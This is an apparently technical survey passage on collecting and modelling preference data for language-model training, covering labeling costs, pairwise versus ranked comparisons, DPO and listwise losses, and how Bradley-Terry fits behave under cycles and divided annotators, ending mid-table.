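*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses rates of 260 tokens a minute and $0.0022 per token for human labeling. If the prompt and each response are 300 tokens long, a pair would take 3.5 minutes and cost $1.98. A ranking of four would take 5.8 minutes and cost $3.30, or $0.86 per equivalent independent comparison. For a ranking of nine, the cost per equivalent comparison falls to $0.53. These estimates assume that people rank nine responses as carefully as they compare two, and that they never reread.

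A list contains close pairs as well as easy ones, and people are less consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The 58.6% figure comes from only 29 comparisons, but random utility models also predict lower agreement on close pairs.

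Pairs of similar items also take longer to compare. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people judged video clips of simulated robots, giving about 14 ratings or 8.7 pairwise preferences a minute. For one robot, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips were so similar. The paper concludes that ratings are more efficient. However, each preference covers two clips, so on average people judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (about 14).

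Most of the research on human effort compares pairs with ratings rather than with rankings. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that judging every possible pair took people longest but produced the ranking they most often recognized as their own. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality using both pairs and ratings. Each expert's rank correlation with the group's consensus ranking ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts also used the rating scale differently. One gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 to 10% of items, and another gave them to 81%. Pairwise judgments and rankings both avoid this problem because they have no scale to interpret, but we can't tell from this result whether experts would agree as well on lists.

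Ratings can still be useful as a first step. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that when the goal is to find the best few items, a comparison that turns out to be between the two worst is wasted. Comparisons are far more effective than ratings once the main contenders are clear. A developer who only needs the best responses could therefore collect a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every response, then ask for an ordering of the responses that got a thumbs-up.

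### Time and consistency with LLM judges

An LLM judge doesn't tire, so the number of calls matters more than the amount of reading. Comparing all pairs among eight responses takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes schemes that use sorting algorithms to reduce the number of calls. For N responses, the number of comparisons is proportional to N log N with heapsort and to N with a fixed number of bubble sort passes. These schemes save calls by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive. If the verdicts contain cycles, the final order depends on which pairs were compared.

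A judge can also rank the whole list in one call. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) ran a pre-registered test of two LLM judges that scored simulated spacecraft landings, ranked groups of them or compared two at a time. Scoring and ranking covered all 6,792 pairs, direct comparisons covered 823, and the experiment cost less than $12. When one craft had crashed, the judges were almost always right. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the simulator's reward only 62–66% of the time. The paper attributes much of that disagreement to the reward, which didn't quite match the goal the judges had been given, and a different format would not remove that kind of error.

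Comparing responses side by side can draw a judge's attention to the wrong differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers and in 9% when it scored each one alone. They also tested pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

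The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old. The scores were stable, but a scale on which most answers tie may miss small but real differences, and the experiment did not measure this loss. Tripathi and colleagues did not test rankings, but they warn that a judge's ranking may depend on which other answers are in the list.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers studying LLM judges worry too much about inconsistent pairwise verdicts. Most inconsistency occurs between items of nearly equal rank, where mistakes hardly affect the overall ranking. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, the usual measures of consistency correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the final ranking. Inconsistent verdicts are less of a concern for building a leaderboard than for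 training with DPO, which uses each pair as a separate example and, as the experiments on ties showed, can learn strong preferences from nearly equal responses.

### Where ranked datasets come from

People supplied the early ranked data, including InstructGPT's. Volunteers ranked alternative replies for OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations released in 2023. But researchers have access to limited human rankings. For their LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues kept only the English prompts in OpenAssistant with exactly three ranked responses, which left about 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for testing.

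Language models then made lists cheaper to collect. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and sorting the scores gives a ranking, often with ties. For Nectar, also from 2023, GPT-4 ranked seven responses per prompt directly. Lambert gives Starling, a popular early family of chatbots based on Nectar, as an example of training with the Plackett-Luce loss.

Since then, human annotators have mostly compared pairs, while recent ranked lists have usually come from reward models. The human judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are pairs with strength ratings. The latter kept 821 of its 972 judgments, from 87 participants, after removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. For *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with the model they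 were going to train, then ranked them by their scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Haldar and colleagues used the same reward model but took the five responses from five models of differing ability, and kept only lists in which neighbouring scores were well separated.

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, ranked captions without having anyone judge them. They started with an accurate description of a video and had a language model insert one error, then a second, and so on, so that each caption contained all the mistakes of the one before. The order is correct as long as each edit makes the caption worse. They object to human rankings because they are expensive and because some responses have no natural order. If a picture shows an empty table, it is unclear whether "a bowl of fruit on a table" is a better caption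 than "a pitcher of water on a table", but a full ranking forces the annotator to choose.

### Early training results: LiPO

In 2024, Liu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of ranking losses for language models. In the main experiments, the policy (the language model being trained) had 770 million parameters, and the reward model that labeled the eight responses to each prompt had 11 billion. The table gives the percentage of the policy's answers that another LLM, acting as judge, preferred to a reference answer.

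| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | OpenAssistant, human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 25.5 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 67.1 | 43.3 | 23.5 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 27.1 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than splitting the list into pairs, as we would expect from the small precision gains above. LiPO-λ, which weights the pairs, did best. The OpenAssistant test set had only 155 prompts, though, so methods with neighbouring scores there differ by only about three answers.

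Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. When shown a summary from each method, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, with no single winner in the remaining cases. For the dialogues, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. LiPO-λ's advantage comes from using the sizes of the labels as well as their order, so these results are weak evidence about whether annotators should supply rankings or pairs.

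Longer lists improved results for most of the losses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as lists grew to eight responses. Longer lists also required more reward-model judgments, so the comparison did not hold the amount of labeling constant.

### Training on the top of the list: *Beyond Pairwise*

The best-known recent evidence for ranked data comes from *Beyond Pairwise* (October 2025), in which Tang and Feng trained three chatbots on the five-response lists described above. One version of DPO used a single pair per prompt, the best and worst responses. The ranked losses used either the best response out of five, or the best two in order with the other three unordered. A second version of DPO used all seven pairs that a top-two ranking implies.

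The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical prompts that works like AlpacaEval 2, and both compare the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Length control adjusts the win rate for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Loss and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge (%) | Training hours |
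|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | not reported | 11.5 |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 1.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, single best | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 3.5 |

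The Mallows top-two loss beats DPO by 12.8 points on raw win rate. The Mallows loss on a single pair gains 8.5 of those points with the same data as DPO, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from changing the loss and one third from adding ranked information. After controlling for length, the 12.8-point advantage shrinks to 0.7 points, and the Plackett-Luce top-two loss falls slightly behind DPO. Much of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers.

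The choice of judge also matters. Every ranked loss beats DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4.1-mini is the judge, but none does when GPT-5-mini is, and the Mallows loss on one pair has the highest score in the table. Results for the other two chatbots are also mixed. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the Mallows top-two loss beats DPO by 6.3 points for Mistral 7B but loses by 2.4 points for Gemma 2 9B.

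DPO may have done poorly on all pairs because it overfit, as happened with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs, so the result is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears. Treating seven pairs as separate examples gives the model about seven times as many examples per prompt, and training took nearly eight times as long. Liu and colleagues kept each prompt's pairs together in LiPO and found that using every pair could improve on sampling one pair at a time. Statistical bias is unlikely to have caused DPO's poor result, because the pairs implied by a top-two ranking meet the condition for safe splitting.

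Tang and Feng also varied how much of the five-response list the Mallows loss used.

| Responses ranked out of five | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Three | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| Four (a full ranking) | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

Ranking two responses beat ranking four by about two points on both AlpacaEval measures, but not on Arena-Hard. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so only the length-controlled difference is clear, and even its standard error reflects the sample of test questions rather than variation between training runs. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and so contain more noise. This is plausible for human judges, but in this experiment the reward model scored all five responses in the same way, and nobody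 checked whether its order was less accurate near the bottom.

When each list had three responses, training on the full ranking did no better on AlpacaEval 2 than training on only which response was best (length-controlled win rates of 39.6% and 40.3%). Much of the benefit of a list may therefore come from the additional losing responses rather than their order.

### What a reward model's rankings can't test

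A reward model gives each response one score, so its rankings can't contain a cycle, and the order of two responses can't depend on what else is in the list. Plackett-Luce and Mallows both model noisy choice, but the rankings in these experiments had no noise of the kind they describe. The experiments compare two ways of training on a fixed order. They don't show which model fits human annotators better, or how well either would work when annotators disagree.

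The single-pair condition also differs from real pairwise annotation. DPO received the best and worst of five responses, and finding those requires judging all five. An annotator who sees just two responses will often see two of similar quality and give a less reliable label. A comparison using pairs collected that way might therefore favour lists more.

The same caution applies to the finding that the Mallows top-two loss matched DPO while using about 40% of the training data. It needed fewer prompts, but the reward model still scored five responses for each one.

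### Comparisons from 2026

Haldar and colleagues compared DPO with Plackett-Luce DPO at an equal number of training steps, which removes the difference in training length that complicates the *Beyond Pairwise* result. They measured how well each trained model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Plackett-Luce DPO scored slightly higher on each of the three models tested, with 0.113, 0.047 and 0.453 against DPO's 0.100, 0.042 and 0.448.

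Training on lists did not always lead to better answers. Llama 8B trained with Plackett-Luce won 48.6% of comparisons against its untrained version, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, so the training had no visible benefit. The Mallows loss did better than Plackett-Luce on all four models in that test, and a version of f-RPO did better still. Unlike Tang and Feng, Haldar and colleagues found that longer rankings kept helping. Their filter may explain the difference, since it removed the lists with close neighbours, where the order is least certain.

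For the caption chains, Blume and colleagues trained two video models with Plackett-Luce on whole chains and with DPO on the top two captions. An LLM judge scored the accuracy and relevance of new captions from 1 to 10. Training on full chains raised the average score by 0.09 to 0.13 points, for example from 7.57 to 7.67. A method that used the whole chain but ignored the order of the losing captions scored about the same as DPO. The order therefore seems to have helped a little, perhaps because the chains had almost no labeling errors. However, the top two captions differ by only one error, and Blume and colleagues did not test DPO on captions further apart in the chain.

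None of these studies limited the annotators' effort. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did so by giving ten experts 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one pairwise and one that displayed groups of behaviours. The group interface led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that favourable to the group interface 17% of the time. The group interface also had an interactive view for exploring the behaviours, so the difference may not be due entirely to the format.

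Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, limited the number of queries to an LLM judge that looked at images of a simulated robot arm. In each round the judge ranked three, four or five images. The reward model learned from these rankings using either Plackett-Luce or all the implied pairs, with the same number of queries for each. One or the other had the highest success rate in two of three tasks, and a method that collected only pairs did best in the third. Plackett-Luce matched or beat the other methods in every task at some list size, but the best size varied, and choosing it after seeing the results gives lists three chances to do best.

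Katkuri and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under Plackett-Luce if the items are well chosen. But in Lee, Yi and Oh's own experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than the Plackett-Luce loss and took less computation. Together with LiPO, this suggests that developers who collect lists don't have to use a listwise loss.

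### Spending the budget on better pairs

Another option under a fixed budget is to generate many responses and label only a few well-chosen pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) take this approach in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* because generating responses costs little compared with human labels. Their method builds a large pool of responses for each prompt and assigns every possible pair a probability of going to an annotator. It favours pairs whose labels would most improve the final policy, which can differ from the pairs that best reveal the scores. For example, a response that the trained model will almost never produce needs no precise score.

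They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best possible one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the same quantity. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, their method of choosing pairs needed fewer labels than common selection rules did. The theory assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it shares that model's weaknesses.

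*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that the best way to select pairs depends on how many labels are available. A scheme designed to gain the most information per comparison worked best when labels were scarce, and one based on overall win counts worked best when labels were almost unlimited.

Choosing pairs before anyone has judged them avoids the selection bias of best-and-worst pairs. It also allows cycles. Annotators who compare A with B, B with C and A with C separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is inconsistent with a single scale. If the same annotators rank all three instead, they have to resolve the contradiction, so it isn't recorded.

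## What a fitted model recovers when its assumptions are false

Training returns scores even when the comparisons form a cycle, and those scores look no different from scores that fit the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data, instead of a model of choice, to work out what such scores mean. A pairwise dataset contains a win probability for each pair that annotators compared, whether or not those probabilities were generated by underlying scores.

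### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Let p(i, j) be the true win probability of response i over response j, and let q(i, j) be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their scores. Let n(i, j) be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss then splits into two parts:

Loss = constant + Σ (over compared pairs) n(i, j) × D[p(i, j) ‖ q(i, j)]

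D[p ‖ q] = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The constant comes from the annotators' unpredictability, which no scores can remove. D is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, and it is zero only when they are equal. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win probabilities, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it.

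If some Bradley-Terry model matches every pair, all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't affect the final scores. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model fits most closely. Pairs that nobody compared have no influence on the scores.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two sets of win probabilities. One set obeyed Bradley-Terry, and the other violated it but had the same closest Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that model's scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it didn't. More data can't eliminate the error in the second case, because even the closest Bradley-Terry model differs from the true probabilities by several percentage points.

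### When the fit is exact

An exact fit requires a positive weight h for each response such that, for every compared pair,

(frequency of "A over B") / (frequency of "B over A") = h(A) / h(B)

Pukdee and colleagues describe a way to build a dataset that guarantees this. For each prompt, the developer draws the winning response from one distribution and, independently, the losing response from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose the loser is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. "A over B" then appears three times as often as "B over A", which matches their weights of 9 and 3. A developer could do this by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one, but the scores would then reflect the two models rather than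 anyone's judgment.

The paper suggests treating strong dependence between winner and loser as a warning that the fit may not be exact. Such dependence arises, for example, when the winner is an edited version of the loser, as in some of the Llama 3 data. Dependence doesn't rule out an exact fit, because independence is sufficient for one but not necessary.

Preference datasets commonly have one pair of responses per prompt. Such a dataset satisfies the condition whenever each response sometimes wins, even if one is an edited version of the other. An exact fit therefore does not provide evidence about pairs that nobody compared.

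### A cycle at 70%

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero for every score, which gives one equation per response: the wins the model predicts for it must equal the wins it actually had. Write a, b and c for the three scores and σ for the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a win probability. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the equations are

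σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 0.7 + 0.3

σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 0.3 + 0.7

σ(c − a) + σ(c − b) = 0.7 + 0.3

Each right-hand side is 1, so the three scores are equal. The model is wrong by 20 points on every pair, but it doesn't rank any response above another.

Now suppose annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either of the other pairs:

10·σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 7 + 0.3

10·σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 3 + 0.7

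σ(c − a) + σ(c − b) = 0.7 + 0.3

The last equation implies that C's score is halfway between A's and B's. If we set C's score to 0, A's to x and B's to −x, the first equation becomes 10·σ(2x) + σ(x) = 7.3, which gives x ≈ 0.36.

| Pair | True win probability | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, A and B compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
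| A over C | 30% | 50% | 59% |

The model now gets one pair nearly right and predicts the wrong winner in the other two. B would have ranked first if annotators had compared B with C most often, and C would have ranked first if they had compared C with A most often. The annotators' opinions are the same in all three cases, so which response ranks first depends only on how often each pair was compared.

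A standard accuracy check would not reveal the problem and would favor the more misleading scores. On new comparisons collected in the same proportions, the unbalanced model picks the winner 63% of the time, compared with a best possible rate of 70%. The balanced model's scores are equal, so it does no better than chance.

This imbalance can arise even in a careful design. If a language model generates A and B ten times as often as C, and the developer pairs its responses at random, A will be paired with B ten times as often as either is paired with C. Methods that select informative pairs also change how much weight each pair gets. How often real judgments form cycles is an empirical question, but the weights matter whenever the preference model fits the data badly, whatever the reason.

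### When annotators want different things

Pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce win probabilities that no Bradley-Terry model matches. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, which is each response's average win probability against the others.

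*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO and to unequal sampling, provided that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The relevant win rate is then how often a response beats a random draw from that distribution, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win.

The proof uses the same kind of equations as the cycle example. Under the sampling condition, every response is compared with the same mix of opponents, so the same increasing function maps each response's score to its predicted win rate. Training makes each predicted win rate equal the actual one, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. If the developer pairs strong responses mostly with strong ones and weak with weak, the mix differs between responses and the proof no longer applies.

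A higher win rate does not always mean a higher average reward. The table applies an example from Shirali and colleagues to the sea salt answers, where A is simple, B is technical and C is cheerful but wrong. Half the annotators want a simple answer and half want a technical one, and each half follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for annotators who want a simple answer | 6 | 1 | 2 |
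| Reward for annotators who want a technical answer | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Fitted score, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0 |

B has the highest average reward, but the fitted model ranks A first. B beats A in only 50.2% of comparisons. However, A beats C 86% of the time and B beats C only 63%, because the annotators who want a simple answer slightly prefer C, the wrong answer, to B, the technical one. To fit all three results, the model predicts that A beats B 58% of the time. Without C in the data, the model would rank B narrowly ahead. No annotator's choice between A and B depends on C, so the reversal comes entirely from the fitting.

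Collecting more anonymous votes doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of annotators mildly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5) and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). That response's average reward is −0.1, below the alternative's 0.5, yet it wins 56% of the votes. A population in which everyone mildly preferred it could produce the same votes. To tell the two populations apart, the developer needs some information about which votes came from the same person or group.

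Average reward is not obviously a better target than Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences. This hurts a minority with a lot at stake, such as low-income students who need information about college grants that most users would rather skip, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. The Bradley-Terry model also measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own noise, so an average gives more influence to people who answer consistently. With Borda count, however, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants B to come first can lower A's score by voting for C over A, even if they think C is worse.

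The two orders agree if hidden context adds independent and identically distributed noise to every response and the noise meets a mild condition, which normal noise does. They can differ when people disagree more about one response than about the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found some evidence of the effect in real data. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and they tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful content. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels preferred it 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both sets of labels, which merged the two criteria into one score, preferred it 25.1% of the time.

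Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option was sampled could change the Borda order, and for 9% it could change the top option. The data are survey answers rather than judgments of chatbot responses, but they suggest that the order often, though not always, stays the same when the sampling changes.

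Full rankings make the sampling condition easier to meet. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs compares every two responses in the list exactly once, so all pairs have equal weight. However, the Borda result covers only pairwise losses, and the Plackett-Luce loss can give a different answer on the same rankings. Suppose half the annotators rank B, A, C and the other half rank C, A, B. Every response wins half of its comparisons with every other, so the all-pairs loss gives three equal scores. Under Plackett-Luce, if A has weight w and the others have weight 1, each ranking has probability

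1/(w + 2) × w/(w + 1)

The likelihood is largest at w = √2, so the fitted model predicts that A beats B 59% of the time. When annotators are divided in this way, Plackett-Luce gives the highest weight to the response that everyone ranks in the middle.

### Near-certain preferences and unseen pairs

A Bradley-Terry model uses the product rule to predict the preference between an unseen pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this prediction can be very unstable when the observed preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose annotators compare A and B only with C, the wrong answer, and 98% prefer B to C. The prediction for A over B then depends on how many prefer A to C.

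| Share preferring A to C | Score gap between A and C | Predicted win probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% |

(The paper prints 0.96 for the last prediction, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

The top and bottom rows differ by only two votes in a hundred, and most datasets have a single vote per pair. Small differences in the training data or the random seed could therefore turn an even contest into a near-certain win.

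The instability arises because the model compares A with B by subtracting B's large lead over C from A's large lead over C, which leaves a small difference between two poorly known numbers. When A nearly always beats B and B nearly always beats C, the leads add up, and the prediction for A over C stays close to 100%. If the two observed win probabilities were equally likely to take any value, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as a given one of them in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But training data are not spread evenly, and developers who keep only clear-cut pairs, or who match every good answer with a bad one, collect the comparisons that determine the order of the good answers least well.

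Xu and Kankanhalli tested the idea by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of the examples comparing them, the second beat the third at a rate that varied from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data made the trained model swing from almost never preferring one animal over another to almost always preferring it. Some of these swings fell outside the range the theory predicts, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

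They also prove that Plackett-Luce probabilities are less sensitive than Bradley-Terry ones, and recommend longer rankings for that reason. But the theorem applies to the probability of a whole ranking. Plackett-Luce gives each pair the same win probabilities as Bradley-Terry, so its prediction for A over B is just as unstable for the same score gaps. Rankings help instead because an annotator who ranks A, B and C has to compare A with B directly.

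Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure, connectivity, of how well a dataset covers the comparisons that matter later. Connectivity is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback responses. The SHP dataset had almost five times the connectivity of Anthropic's dialogue data and gave higher accuracy (78.4% against 74.0%), even though its score gaps were smaller. Four datasets are too few to validate the measure, and the Anthropic data also differ in subject, with more emphasis on safety.

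### From the scores to the policy

Errors in the scores grow when they reach the policy. The policy that maximizes the score minus the KL penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(s(y)/β)

A score gap between two responses therefore multiplies their odds under the reference model by e^(gap/β). In the unbalanced cycle, A's score is 0.36 above C's. With β at 0.1, the policy's odds of producing A rather than C are about 35 times the reference model's, although 70% of annotators prefer C.

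In DPO the score is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so the Borda order applies to how much training raises each response's probability relative to the reference model, not to the probabilities themselves. A response that was very rare under the reference model can have the highest score and still be rare after training.

Even accurate scores can produce a lopsided policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% the other. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the score gives the majority's choice every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this preference collapse. With a KL penalty of weight β, and a reference model that assigns both responses equal probability, the policy gives the majority's choice 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 0.02.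 An error that moves a predicted win probability from 49% to 51% is therefore negligible in the reward model, but at a low β it reverses which response users see most often.

### When a wrong model still ranks correctly

A reward model can predict the wrong win probabilities and still be useful. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a developer who wants the best response only needs the model to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. If a system generates several responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one, changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response the user sees.

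The argument assumes that each response has one true score and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly as the gap between two scores grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this, as do many others. The Borda result explains why a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks responses by their true scores when the noise has a different shape. If response A's true score is higher than response B's, A does at least as well as B against every opponent and beats B in most of their direct comparisons. A therefore has the higher win rate, and when all responses face the same mix of opponents, it gets the higher fitted score.

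When some pairs of answers are compared more often than others, a Bradley-Terry model can rank answers wrongly even if each has a single true score. Suppose annotators follow the Thurstone model and the true scores, in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions, are 3.1 for B, 3.0 for A, 1.6 for a fourth answer D and 0 for C. The developer compares only A with C, D with C, and B with D. A Bradley-Terry model fits these three pairs perfectly with scores of 6.6 for A, 5.5 for B, 2.8 for D and 0 for C, which wrongly puts A above B. This happens because the log-odds scale stretches the one large gap between A and C more than the two medium gaps, B to D and D to C, that separate B from C. More votes on the same three pairs would not correct the order.

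Assuming a true score also excludes the most troublesome cases. If preferences form a cycle, with each response beating the next 70% of the time, there is no correct order to recover. When annotators want different things, the majority's order can differ from the order of average rewards, and somebody has to decide which one counts as correct.

Sun and colleagues also derive a numerical guarantee, but it is informative only if the model disagrees with fewer than one in sixteen labels (6.25%). InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and at that rate any model would disagree with at least about 16% of their individual labels. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for data that noisy, which leaves only the general argument.

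Order consistency is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 have the same order as scores of 30, 2 and 1 but lead to very different policies.

The order may still be largely correct when the model fits poorly. Shirali and colleagues relabeled Anthropic's dialogue data with votes from three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text, respectively. A standard reward model trained on the pooled votes ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, while DPO did so for 67.4%. Both methods should produce the same order in theory, so most of DPO's additional errors probably came from training rather than the choice model.

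## Testing transitivity in human and machine rankings

When judgments form a cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them, and the scores learned in training depend on which pairs annotators compared most often. How much this matters depends on how often annotators produce cycles and whether the same cycles would appear if they judged the pairs again.

### Collecting the comparisons

The basic unit of a transitivity test is a triple, which consists of three responses to the same prompt and a judgment on each pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, any cycle implies a cycle of three, so longer cycles need no separate check. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D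 form one.

To test transitivity, the annotator has to judge the pairs separately, because a full ranking puts the responses in a single order and so hides any cycle that separate comparisons would reveal.

Many pairwise datasets can't contain cycles either. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, there are no triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all come from discussion sites, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it earned a higher score. These preferences follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle.

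The result also depends on which triples are tested. Annotators, human or machine, rarely produce a cycle when comparing a good, a middling and a poor answer, but often do when the three answers are similar in quality. A developer should therefore choose the triples before seeing any judgments, with roughly the same mix of close and easy comparisons as the training data. The developer should also show each pair in both orders, because a habit of favouring the first answer can create cycles by itself.

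If annotators compare every pair among n responses once, the number of cycles follows from the win counts alone. Let w be the number of wins for a response. Then

Cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Five responses with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins therefore have 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3 cyclic triples.

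### How many cycles chance produces

The three pairwise comparisons among three items have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so an annotator who flips coins produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Annotators who fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly also produce some cycles, and the table shows how many to expect if their votes are independent.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Cycles from one vote per pair | Cycles from the majority of nine votes per pair |
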